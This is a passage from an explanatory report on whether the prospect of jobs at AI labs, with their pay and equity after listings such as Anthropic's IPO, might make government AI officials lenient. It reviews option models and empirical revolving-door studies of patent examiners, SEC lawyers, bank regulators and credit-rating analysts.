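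After a company goes public, agreements called lock-ups usually make existing staff wait before they can sell all their shares. Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) listed further possible release dates 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculated that about 1.6 billion shares would become eligible for sale by early February 2027, and another 1.7 billion after the company's annual results. An official who joined in 2027 would probably avoid most of these restrictions, since the lock-up should be over by the time their first shares vested.

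After a listing, the grant's value also depends on the market price of the shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.30. Within five days of the debut, they fell below the $83 offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They reached a low of $75.61 on 24 November, 32 per cent below the opening price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 4 December they were back at $91.88, after rising 11 per cent in a day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

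### Three worked cases

Labs do not publish what they pay former officials, so the cases below use assumed offers. The low case might be a junior policy post. The middle case might be a senior policy post or an ordinary technical one, with a package of $850,000 a year, well under Anthropic's average personnel cost. The high case is a post for a senior researcher whom several companies want, with a package of $2.5 million a year.

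Each case assumes that the official works at the lab for four years, receives a quarter of the grant each year, and would otherwise have stayed in government. The calculation deducts 40 per cent of the extra income for tax, and discounts future pay by 10 per cent a year because money later is worth less than money now and shares are risky.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab salary per year | $250,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
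| Equity grant over four years | $400,000 | $2 million | $8 million |
| Government salary per year | $180,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| G after tax and discounting | $323,000 | $1.24 million | $4.37 million |
| G if shares fall by a third after the grant | $260,000 | $919,000 | $3.11 million |
| Chance of being hired | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected value of the prospect | $16,000 | $247,000 | $2.19 million |
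| Value of a two-point rise in that chance | $6,000 | $25,000 | $87,000 |

In the middle case, the official gets $650,000 a year more than in government, or $390,000 after tax. Over four years, that is worth $1.24 million after discounting. The expected value is 20 per cent of that, or $247,000, before allowing for any fall in the share price. But the incentive to soften depends on how much the official's conduct changes the chance of an offer, so the last row is more relevant.

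A share-price fall like November's would cut the middle-case estimate by about a quarter, which still leaves a large gain. It would hurt only people whose grants the company had already converted into a fixed number of shares. An official who joined after the fall would get more shares for the same dollar amount.

The choice of next best option matters more. An official in the middle case who could earn $600,000 a year at a software company would gain only $475,000 from the lab job, not $1.24 million. Many technical officials have such alternatives, so comparing lab pay with government pay overstates how much they need the labs. Government pay is the wrong comparison for political appointees whose posts are about to end, because their next job might be at a law firm, a think tank or a university, which pay very different salaries.

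Staying for less than four years also reduces the gain. An official in the middle case who left after one year, with a quarter of the grant, would gain about $355,000. If none of the grant vested until the end of that year, an official who left a month earlier would lose most of that gain.

### The job as a call option

Charles-Cadogan treats a future job as a financial option. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder uses it if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price, and otherwise lets it lapse. An official can similarly take a company job if it proves valuable enough and stay in government if it does not. The payoff is

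max(αV − K, 0),

where V is the value of the firm, α is the share of it that the official expects to receive, and K is the value of the official's current pay. The "max" means that the payoff can't fall below zero, since nobody has to take the job.

Suppose α is 0.0002 per cent and K is $0.6 million, or four years at $150,000. If the firm is worth $500 billion, the official's share is worth $1 million and the payoff is $0.4 million. If the firm's value doubles to $1 trillion, the share is worth $2 million and the payoff is $1.4 million, three and a half times as large.

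The floor at zero also makes risk attractive. If the firm has an even chance of being worth $200 billion or $800 billion, its average value is still $500 billion, but the official would receive either nothing or $1 million. That averages $0.5 million, compared with $0.4 million when the firm's value was certain. The official would therefore benefit from decisions that made the firm riskier, even if they did not raise its average value. At an AI testing body, that might mean allowing a release that could either win a huge market or end in disaster.

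Charles-Cadogan focuses on debt. In the paper's illustrative numerical example, a regulator's favourable signals raise the firm's value by 16 per cent and the regulator's payoff by 40 per cent, but the firm's debt grows faster than its value, bringing the firm closer to bankruptcy. The example gives the regulator 5 per cent of the firm. A stake of that size would have been worth $75 billion at Anthropic's IPO price, nearly four times Fore's figure for each co-founder's stake.

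The model may describe some start-ups well, but it fits a job at a large lab badly. It assumes that the official's share α stays fixed while V changes. If a lab sets a grant in dollars and converts it into shares at the price on the hiring date, α shrinks as V grows. A $2 million grant would convert to about 24,100 Anthropic shares at $83 each, or half as many at $166. The grant would be worth $2 million at either price, so an official would gain nothing from doubling the share price before joining.

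An official would gain more if the share price were low on the hiring date and rose afterwards. A $2 million grant converted to shares at Anthropic's opening price of $111.50 would have been worth about $1.65 million on 4 December, compared with about $2.24 million if converted at the 24 November close of $81.91. The official might therefore prefer that a decision favouring the lab take effect after the hiring date. But investors usually react as soon as they expect a decision, so this would work only if the official knew something investors did not.

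The model is more likely to apply to an unlisted lab. If the lab converts grants into equity at the price from its last funding round, and its value has since risen by 30 per cent, a nominal $2 million grant is worth $2.6 million. The official would therefore share in any increase in value between the funding round and the hiring date. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, gave 2027 as the expected year for OpenAI's listing, so this gap could matter there for some time yet. A highly valued lab can also afford bigger grants, though that benefits every recruit.

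Even with a fixed share of a lab, most officials could do little to raise that share's value. If the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, a share of 0.0002 per cent is worth $3 million. A decision that raised the lab's value by 1 per cent would be worth $15 billion to its shareholders and $30,000 to the official, but few decisions by a tester or a policy adviser could have that much effect. A decision that raised it by a thousandth of a per cent would bring the official $30. Export controls may well move a lab's value by several per cent, but ministers decide on those. For most AI officials, a better chance of a job offer is a far more plausible reward for leniency than a higher share price.

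The model also leaves out the lab's salary. In the middle case, the official would earn $1.4 million in salary over four years at the lab, compared with $0.8 million in government. The lab job would pay more even if the shares became worthless, so the floor at zero never applies. Each extra dollar of firm value is then worth the same to the official, so the official gains nothing from making the firm riskier. The floor would matter for someone with a well-paid alternative outside government, who would take the lab job only if the shares were valuable enough.

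Charles-Cadogan cites research showing that federal employees give up pay to keep private-sector jobs open to them. This suggests that officials value the prospect of such jobs, but not that they value it more when a company's share price rises. The paper's historical cases are weaker evidence. Lehman Brothers lacked a binding regulator, and the head of Silicon Valley Bank sat on the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank while running his own. Only the Signature Bank case involves a job after public office. Barney Frank joined that bank's board after leaving Congress, and he denied that the post had changed his views on regulation. The rollback of banking rules that the paper discusses came in 2018, after he had left office.

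In Charles-Cadogan's model, the official chooses when to leave as well as how to regulate. Comparing the prospect of a lab job to an option can mislead here. Someone who owns an option can often benefit by waiting, but an official who has not yet joined a lab misses any growth in its share price in the meantime. An official who expects OpenAI's value to jump when it lists therefore has a reason to join before then. A coming listing may make officials leave sooner without making them more lenient while they remain. A wave of resignations before a listing would show that officials cared about the money, but it would be weak evidence of how they had treated the lab. Leaving sooner might even give them less time to do the lab favours.

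### Technical and policy staff

The officials with the most to gain from a lab job may have the least reason to soften their conduct. Labs would hire many skilled researchers regardless of what they had done in office, so leniency can hardly improve their chances. A soft report that raised a senior researcher's chance of an offer by 0.2 percentage points would be worth about $9,000 to the researcher in the high case. One that raised a policy adviser's chance by five points would be worth about $62,000 in the middle case, even though the adviser's job would pay far less than the researcher's.

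OpenAI hired both a researcher and a policy specialist in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google within days of the announcement that Dean Ball would lead a policy team. The Next Web linked both hires to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing. A researcher's skills are useful to any lab and will probably stay useful for years, but a policy specialist's value can depend on who is in power, which former colleagues are still in government, and whether those colleagues trust the specialist.

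Policy staff may be less of a concern than this suggests, because the relationships a lab most wants from them are with other officials. A former official who was hard on the labs may be more persuasive in Washington than one known for being friendly to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Axios that he expected to disagree with Ball on some things and that the company would be "better for having him pressure-test" its thinking. A company would naturally say this about a prominent critic it had just hired, but the remark is still a reason not to assume that labs want only friendly policy staff.

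Policy contacts lose value as former colleagues leave office, which gives policy staff a reason to move to a lab quickly. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the rest of government, because an adviser who angered an agency by giving a lab special treatment might damage the contacts that made the adviser worth hiring.

### Competition among labs

Competition for staff makes officials less dependent on any one lab. Suppose an official has a 20 per cent chance of an offer from a single lab and would lose that chance entirely by offending it. With three labs, each independently offering the same chance, the official has a 49 per cent chance of at least one offer. Offending one lab would reduce this to 36 per cent, a loss of 13 points instead of 20. With five labs, the loss would be about 8 points.

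An official who already expects two offers has even less to fear. If one lab's job is worth $1.24 million and another's $1.1 million, offending the first costs the official the $140,000 difference. Labs short of staff would also find it hard to reject good people over an old disagreement.

This protection works only if the labs judge the official separately. A strict testing rule that applies to all of them, or a reputation for being difficult, could put every offer at risk. The labs may also differ in whom they want. The Next Web described OpenAI as having had a smoother time in Washington than its rivals, and contrasted this with the administration's export restrictions on Anthropic. An official closely associated with one side of that dispute might have only one realistic employer among the frontier labs.

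Competition also raises pay, which makes lab jobs more attractive relative to staying in government. An official with several good prospects may have little reason to favour one lab but more reason to avoid upsetting the industry.

### Influence, access and mission

Some officials would take a lab job for less than they could earn elsewhere. Ball told Axios that he saw OpenAI as a chance to shape a new kind of institution while it was still forming, and he praised its technical record and its staff. An official who believes that labs will make the most important decisions about AI may reasonably want to take part in them, whatever the pay.

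One way to include such motives in the calculation is to ask how much pay an official would give up for them. If someone in the middle case would accept $200,000 a year less to work at a lab than at an otherwise identical company, the lab's non-monetary attractions add about $380,000 to G after tax and discounting. For someone who thinks the labs are doing harm, the adjustment is negative and may be large enough to remove the incentive.

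The estimate also has to include what officials would lose by leaving government. AISI advertises early access to several companies' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, influence over how governments deal with AI, and freedom from "product pressure". A lab can let its staff study its own models much more closely, but it can't normally let them test competitors' models before release. A tester who values independence might need a large pay rise just to make up for what they would lose.

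A new employee may also have less formal influence at a lab than they hope. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders that lets them vote on certain limited matters and has no financial value. A single share controlled by the co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. An ordinary employee's vote adds little, though a senior policy hire may still influence decisions by persuading the people who make them.

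Belief in a lab's mission is the hardest motive to value. Fore reported that Anthropic tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. An official who shares that belief might find a job there very attractive even at a modest salary. But the same belief could make the official lenient with the lab even if they never considered working there, which would be matching rather than softening. Counting all of that belief in G would therefore overstate how much of the official's conduct a job prospect could explain.

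## Comparing future leavers with the colleagues who stayed

Researchers comparing officials who left for industry with colleagues who stayed have to distinguish softening from matching, where the official and the company agreed all along. The most convincing attempt is Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), which linked over a million patent applications to the American examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

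### How examiners decide

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention. The claims in the application state what the patent would cover. The examiner usually rejects some or all of them at first, and the applicant narrows them or drops some. This can go on for several rounds, until the examiner allows enough to satisfy the applicant or the applicant gives up. Almost any application could succeed if the applicant narrowed it far enough, so abandonment generally means the examiner insisted on claims too narrow to be worth having.

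Most inventors pay a law firm to handle their patent applications, and the future employers in the study are nearly all law firms, not the companies they represent. When the US Patent and Trademark Office rejected claims in Google's 1998 application for its PageRank search method, the cover sheet named the examiner and the law firm, Harrity & Snyder of Fairfax, Virginia, but not Google. The firm therefore knew which examiner had made the decision, and the examiner was aware of this.

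Examiners also have wide discretion. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but supervisors have their own cases and gain from high output, so their approval is mostly a formality. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000. Patent agents at law firms can expect $100,000 or more, and patent attorneys can start at up to $160,000. In a summary published in September 2018, Tabakovic and Wollmann argued that this gap is fairly narrow, and that their results therefore probably understate the problem at many other regulators. That follows only if leniency helps officials at those regulators get industry jobs as much as it helps examiners get jobs at law firms.

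### Separating favour from honest opinion

Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's treatment of a firm with the equation

y = θx + η + ε.

Here y is how much patent protection the examiner gives the firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The term η is the protection the examiner honestly thinks the firm should get, for reasons that may also make it an attractive employer. The last term, ε, covers reasons unrelated to the firm's appeal as an employer. Softening means θ is greater than zero. Matching means η and x rise together, so examiners give more patents to the firms they would like to join even if θ is zero.

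Nobody can observe x directly, so the researchers used later hiring as a stand-in. They used public records to identify the examiner, the law firm and the outcome for each application. Anyone who represents inventors before the patent office must appear on a public roster that lists their employer. The researchers compared copies of the roster from 2009 to 2015 to see which examiners had left to join which firms. Their main sample contains 1,023,669 applications, of which 63 per cent ended in a patent. Examiners who later moved to a firm handled 7 per cent of the applications. The sample leaves out examiners who served more than ten years, so it does not compare young leavers with lifelong civil servants.

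The office sends each application to an "art unit", a group of examiners who cover a very narrow technology. One unit deals with the mechanical parts of disk drives, for example, and others deal with their signal processing. Within the unit, the choice of examiner is close to random. This removes one explanation for a high approval rate other than leniency, which is that examiners hoping to join a firm chose its strongest applications. The office does not draw lots, so the claim of near-randomness depends on other evidence, mainly research by Righi and Simcoe, who found that examiners specialise in particular technologies but not in more valuable applications or in ones with longer claims.

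Simply comparing leavers with stayers would still mislead. The leavers' approval rate was about 4.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues', whichever firm had filed the application. The researchers read very little into this, since people who leave early may be more generous for many reasons. Success rates also vary between firms. Finnegan Henderson hired 48 examiners, more than any other firm, but only 54 per cent of its applications succeeded. Harrity & Harrity hired 11 and had a success rate of 88 per cent. Firms take on different clients and write applications of different quality, so raw success rates can't show whether examiners favoured a firm.

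The solution is to give each examiner and each firm a separate baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect. Suppose an examiner approves 60 per cent of applications from other firms but 72 per cent of those from the firm she later joins. If examiners generally approve that firm's applications at a rate 4 percentage points higher, then 4 of her 12 extra points reflect the firm. The other 8 are specific to this examiner and this firm, and only those count as possible softening.

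### More patents, and weaker ones

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent. The lowest estimate uses baselines for both examiners and firms, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 13.5 points. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Many law firms never hire an examiner and may file different kinds of application, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only firms that had hired at least one. This removed about 70 per cent of the sample but changed the estimates only slightly, to between 7.6 and 11.3 points.

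Examiners also seem to have given future employers broader patents. A strict examiner makes the applicant add words that narrow the claims, and the shortest independent claim in an application typically grows by about 65 words before approval. When the firm later hired the examiner, that claim grew by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. The researchers treat this as secondary evidence because the data on claims contained errors they could not correct.

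They measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. Patents that examiners had granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations than others. (These figures treat changes in logarithms as percentages, and an exact conversion gives 19 to 24 per cent.) If examiners had approved more of a firm's applications because the inventions were better, the resulting patents should have received at least as many citations as others. Lower standards would lead to fewer citations per patent, since the extra patents would be ones that a stricter examiner would have rejected. Matching could still explain the result if an examiner sincerely held a lower standard for the kind of application that the firm tended to write.

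In general, however, the patents leavers granted drew about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents. The leavers may have been better examiners than those who stayed, except when a likely employer was involved. This is one reason the researchers do not think their results justify barring examiners from law firm jobs.

The main estimates did not change in the July 2024 revision, which gives the same ranges for approvals and citations as Tabakovic and Wollmann's 2018 summary.

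### Testing the matching explanation

An examiner may have an affinity with one particular firm, which separate baselines can't remove. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore excluded all applications from the examiner's future employer and looked at nearby firms that might have hired the examiner but did not. Someone who wants to work in Chicago can't know which Chicago firm will have a vacancy, so they have a reason to please several. With baselines for examiners and cities, examiners' approval rates were 5 percentage points higher for firms in the same postal district as their future employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

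Matching could explain this only if an examiner shared the outlook of a whole neighbourhood of law firms. Nearly half of the leavers stayed around Washington, and firms in the District of Columbia had a success rate of 82 per cent, so without baselines for each city, anyone who joined a firm there would tend to look lenient. But adding those baselines raised the estimates slightly.

Personal acquaintance is harder to rule out. Lawyers can ask to meet an examiner, usually at the office's headquarters in Virginia, and examiners do not have to record these meetings. An examiner who made friends among the lawyers of one city might help them out of friendship, not in hope of a job, and still join one of their firms later. The citation evidence is also weaker for nearby firms. Patents for firms in the same postal district drew 6 to 8 per cent fewer citations, but in the models for count data this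 difference could be due to chance.

The gap in approvals also varied with the job market. Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in a year of strong growth such as 2005 as in a bad year such as 2009. In years of strong private-sector job growth, examiners approved about 16 percentage points more of their future employers' applications, compared with 7.4 points more in weak years. An examiner who just liked a firm's work should have liked it as much in a recession, whereas pleasing a firm is worth more when it is hiring. However, this comparison relies on only about 15 yearly estimates, and the people who leave in a boom may differ from those who leave in a slump.

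Cause and effect might also run the other way. An examiner who happened to receive several good applications from one firm might approve them and then want to work there. Or a firm might offer a job to an examiner who had been approving its applications, even though the examiner had not been lenient in order to get one. The researchers therefore looked for a preference that examiners had before they joined the office, and used the location of their university. Leavers tended to join firms near their old university, and while still examiners they approved more applications from firms near it. Colleagues who stayed did not favour firms near theirs.

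This is a clever way to establish that the preference came first, but it deserves less weight than the other checks. People who move back to the area where they studied may always have been fonder of it than people who don't, and might have favoured its firms anyway. The paper's table for this test also seems to contain a mistake. It lists 952,162 applications for a sample supposedly limited to leavers, who handled only about 72,000 applications in the main sample.

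### What the study leaves open

None of these results shows that an examiner and a firm struck a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or examiners' ordinary reluctance to annoy someone they are about to ask for a favour, would produce the same figures. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, cite one case of proven corruption. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, inflated the price of an aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer. She pleaded guilty to a felony and received a nine-month sentence.

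A law firm may want an examiner who approved its weaker applications, even though studies of some other regulators find that strictness is rewarded. In their 2018 summary, Tabakovic and Wollmann suggested that leniency towards one firm does little to hide an examiner's ability, because firms can read the examiner's responses to everyone else's applications. An examiner can also approve an application while making clear that he or she has seen its weak points, much as an academic reviewer can list a paper's faults and still recommend it.

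Comparing leavers with stayers may also understate softening, because the stayers could have joined law firms too. An examiner who courted a firm for years but never got an offer counts as a stayer. If every examiner were a little lenient toward attractive employers, that leniency would be part of the baseline, and the study would measure only the extra leniency of those who eventually moved.

For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the patent office would be better off if law firms never hired examiners. The prospect of a law firm job may attract able people to the office and make them work harder on most of their cases. Measuring these effects would require data on examiners who had no such prospect, and the study has none.

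### Leniency just before the move

If officials soften their conduct to get a job, they should be most lenient around the time they are looking for one. Katic and Kim (2024), in *Caught in the Revolving Door*, examined this at the US Department of Agriculture, which regulates genetically engineered crops. They studied officials who later became lobbyists, either in-house or for hire. Companies got faster approval for new crops just before an official joined them as an in-house lobbyist, but not earlier or after the official had arrived.

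Shared views would not explain this pattern well, because an official who had always agreed with a company should have been helpful to it for years. The advantage also appeared only before moves to in-house jobs, which suggests that the prospective job influenced officials' conduct. An official heading to a lobbying firm with many clients would have less reason to favour any one company.

Speed is an imperfect measure of leniency, however, since an official can approve a safe crop quickly without doing anyone a favour. Close contact over an important application might also lead both to a quick decision and to a job offer. The result still matters for other studies, because an analysis that averaged an official's decisions over a whole career could easily miss a few months of leniency at the end.

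Writers on the revolving door often mention a similar finding about the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. They say that commissioners who later took industry jobs supported the industry more in their last year in office, and usually cite a 1986 study by Cohen. But Emery and Faccio place that study among those in which lenient regulators were less likely to move to the industry. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) cites it only as evidence that the revolving door influences regulators, without specifying the direction.

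These accounts are compatible if the commissioners who later went to industry were stricter than their colleagues for most of their terms and then eased off before leaving. But the commission has only a few members at a time, and they decide cases together, so even a clear last-year effect would be much weaker evidence than the patent results.

Emery and Faccio's own findings mostly concern what happens after officials move to firms. They traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts at 12,869 firms and examined which firms won contracts from which federal agencies. When a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74 to 87 per cent, compared with the period three or more years before the appointment. Appointing people who had been out of government for longer brought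 no such gain, which suggests that firms benefit from fresh knowledge or contacts. Firms were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and their price increases were 24 per cent larger. This may cost the public money, but these results don't measure conduct in office, because the officials had already left the agency.

Firms were also 75 per cent more likely to win a contract in the year before the appointment, when the official might still have been in government. The official's knowledge can hardly explain this, because the official had yet to bring it to the firm. Emery and Faccio still consider this limited evidence of favours. A firm that has just won a contract may hire someone from the agency to help carry it out, and the researchers could not link the earlier gains to officials in the most powerful posts. They also tracked firms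 and agencies from year to year rather than individual decisions, so they could not establish whether the person hired played any part in the award.

### What made the patent study possible

The patent office is unusual because a named individual makes each decision. If a committee had made the decisions, or the office had withheld examiners' names, Tabakovic and Wollmann could have shown only that some firms did better than others. Law firms would also have struggled to tell whom to reward, so identifying the examiner behind each decision makes softening measurable and also more likely. The roster of practitioners was equally important, because it recorded where examiners went whether or not anyone had found the move suspicious.

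Because cases were assigned almost at random, leavers and stayers judged similar work. If managers had instead given each company's file to the official who knew that company best, the same official would have handled it year after year. A researcher would then have had no colleague's decisions to compare with, and familiarity with the company could have explained both the approvals and the later job.

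The decisions were also alike, and there were a great many of them. A researcher needs about 470 decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 63 to 71.5 per cent, and more if a few officials made most of the decisions. A body that tests a few AI models a year makes far fewer decisions than that.

Finally, citations gave the researchers a measure of patent quality that did not depend on the examiner's own judgement. Without it, they could not have told whether the extra approvals were favours or corrections to an office that was too strict. But patents gather citations over many years, and luck plays a large part. The average patent in the sample had 11.6 citations, but many had none and one had 3,072, so the researchers needed hundreds of thousands of patents to detect a difference in quality.

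## Checking whether employers reward strict officials instead

Patent examiners were more generous to the law firms that later hired them. If the schooling hypothesis is right, officials elsewhere who want industry jobs should be stricter than their colleagues, because employers will be looking for skill and rigour. Researchers have found some support for this among bank regulators, credit-rating analysts and lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. But they also found signs that the analysts did favours for particular employers.

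### Lawyers at the SEC

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 31 per cent had left for private law firms, 11 per cent had left for other employers, and the rest were still at the SEC.

The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and by whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. A lawyer who charges a chief executive makes an influential enemy and can expect a harder fight. Wins would have been a poor measure, because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement, and a settlement can mean either side gave way.

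Lawyers who left for law firms were not much tougher than the others. They obtained larger damages in cases that produced any, but did not differ on the other measures. There was a clearer difference between the firms that hired them. Those that defended clients against the SEC most often seem to have hired lawyers who had been harder on defendants. The researchers scored each firm by how often it had done this work in their sample, since SEC experience should be worth most to firms that do it regularly. Compared with lawyers hired by a firm at the median score, those hired by a firm at the 75th percentile had obtained 28 per cent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. The last result narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the damages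 result is no longer significant when the researchers rank firms by prestige instead.

Very able lawyers might get both tough results and good jobs without adjusting their conduct to please an employer. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for an elite law degree, experience and the estimated chance of leaving, but these are rough measures of ability. Whether talent or effort explains the pattern matters less for the softening claim than for the schooling hypothesis, because in either case a tough record did not keep these lawyers out of the firms where their experience was worth most.

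The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), mentions in its abstract two of the subgroups where the results differed. For Washington lawyers, the link between joining a specialist firm and bringing criminal proceedings was weaker, and possibly reversed. Washington staff have more access to senior SEC officials, so law firms may value them more for their contacts. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defending firms employed more of its former lawyers. This may be weak evidence about the effect of future jobs, because the former lawyers could have influenced their old colleagues after leaving.

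Lawyers in their last year at the SEC also charged fewer chief executives. Katic and Kim found similar leniency among Department of Agriculture officials just before they moved. But only 15 of the SEC lawyers who left had cases both in their last year and earlier, and comparing those cases showed no difference. The researchers made five such comparisons, with three outcomes each, so chance alone would produce about one statistically significant result. They found four, one of which pointed towards greater strictness.

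A more serious limitation is that none of the lawyers joined a firm that had opposed them in a case, so the study cannot show how they would have treated a future employer on the opposing side. It also covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could have argued for dropping the investigation, and the SEC does not publish a list of dropped investigations. In an article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, deHaan added that leavers might have picked the cases that looked easiest to win.

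The researchers tried to check for this indirectly. The SEC has little choice but to act on a heavily publicised scandal, so a lenient lawyer could be lenient only in the penalties, and the researchers found no sign of that. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, still judged the study's limitations too great for meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh on the narrow finding about whom specialist firms hired, but fair on the broader claim that job prospects made the lawyers tougher. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found evidence against that claim at the same agency, where some attorneys enforced more after a new rule restricted their outside jobs.

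### Bank regulators

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) had a much larger sample but far less information about each person. They collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators and traced their job changes between 1988 and 2013.

The researchers reasoned that if banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave for private jobs when their agency is being harsh. If banks instead want people who understand the rules, more regulators should leave at those times, because their knowledge is worth most. The researchers measured harshness by counting the most severe orders each federal agency issued in each state and year, such as orders that stop a bank from growing or force it to sell assets.

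When and where agencies issued more of these orders, more people joined the regulators and slightly more left for private jobs. The effect on arrivals was about six times the effect on departures. Both effects remained when the researchers compared states within the same year, so a national boom or recession cannot fully explain them.

This is weak evidence against a simple trade of leniency for jobs, because Lucca and colleagues did not measure how strict any individual was. Banks under heavy enforcement need staff who can deal with regulators. They could have hired the most lenient examiners from the strictest offices, and the totals would look the same. The researchers call the evidence "admittedly naïve". Chicago Booth's article says the study shows that regulators who moved to the private sector had been tougher beforehand, but the data cannot support a claim about individuals.

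The CVs do show that regulators struggle to keep educated staff. The median stay was six years, and people with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others. Banks evidently want skilled people, as the schooling hypothesis requires, but a degree is not evidence of how its holder treated banks.

Evidence about agency heads is closer to individual conduct, since they can set enforcement policy. Duchin and colleagues examined the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 and found that those with revolving-door careers enforced more strictly than their peers. But the researchers included only people who had worked in business both before and after the post in the revolving-door group, so earlier business experience could explain the strictness just as well as the hope of a later job.

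### Accurate analysts who also did favours

In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the finance researcher Elisabeth Kempf presents evidence that at least partly contradicts Barney Frank's claim that it goes against human nature to criticise a company and then hope it will hire you. Frank is a former congressman who later joined Signature Bank's board. Kempf studied 245 analysts at Moody's, a credit-rating agency, who rated securities built from mortgages and other loans between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks sold the securities and wanted high ratings for them, and 27 per cent of the analysts went on to work for a prestigious investment bank.

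Like officials, the analysts judged products for the public's benefit and could later work for the companies that made them, although rating agencies are themselves private companies. A separate team at Moody's reviewed each rating afterwards and changed it if it no longer looked right, a check that most official work lacks. In the 2017 version of the paper, Kempf measured each analyst's inaccuracy by the gap between the first rating and the rating three years later. She compared analysts who had rated the same type of security in the same half-year, so that a collapse in one market would not make its analysts look incompetent.

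The average analyst had about a 7 per cent chance of moving to an investment bank by the end of the following half-year. The chance was 5.5 percentage points higher for an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate. The result also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which Moody's reviewers could not influence.

Kempf then looked for evidence that analysts had worked harder because banks might hire them. On 18 occasions an investment bank announced that it would start selling a type of security it had not sold before, which improved the job prospects of the analysts who rated that type. Their ratings became 0.9 to 1.1 notches more accurate than those of analysts in other markets (a notch is one step on Moody's 21-step scale). The improvement was concentrated among analysts whose background made a move to a bank more likely. A change in the market should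 have affected everyone who rated those securities, so this pattern is fairly good evidence that the prospect of a job increased effort. In the final version of the paper, she estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, seems to contradict this. It found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers relative to other agencies' ratings, by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 notches according to Chicago Booth. These ratings were also less informative than usual when judged against market measures of the companies' credit quality. They should have been more informative if the analysts had rated the companies higher because they knew them unusually well.

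The two studies are compatible. Suppose an analyst rates 50 deals, four of them for a bank she hopes to join. She is 0.5 notches more accurate than her colleagues on the other 46 deals and 0.2 notches less accurate on the bank's four. On average she is still 0.44 notches more accurate, so a study of her overall record would not reveal the favours.

Kempf found that optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chances with investment banks in general, but did help with a bank whose deals the analyst was currently rating. Even with such a bank, overall accuracy mattered about four times as much. Only 14 of the 66 analysts who joined investment banks had rated their new employer's products in their last year at Moody's. Most therefore had little opportunity to favour their future employer shortly before leaving, and a good general reputation was their best route to a job.

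### When strictness pays

Kempf noticed that studies of everyone who left tend to find better or stricter work, while studies of how leavers treated their future employers tend to find favours. The results therefore disagree partly because the studies measured different things. The rest of the disagreement probably depends on the job and on what the employer can see.

Employers that need technical skill have reason to value strictness when strict work is also good work. Investment banks design securities to obtain a particular rating, so they need people who understand how ratings are made, and the most accurate analysts presumably understand this best. An accurate record matters less to employers that need introductions and goodwill. The weaker result for SEC lawyers in Washington would fit this explanation, though they are only one subgroup.

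Employers can reward good work only if they can recognise it. Moody's published its ratings with the reasons for them and the names of the analysts, so a bank could judge an analyst it had never met. Bank examiners' ratings are confidential, so other banks have little besides reputation to judge an examiner by. The bank under examination will know whether the examiner was easy to deal with, but it may be unable to tell a rigorous examiner from an unreasonable one.

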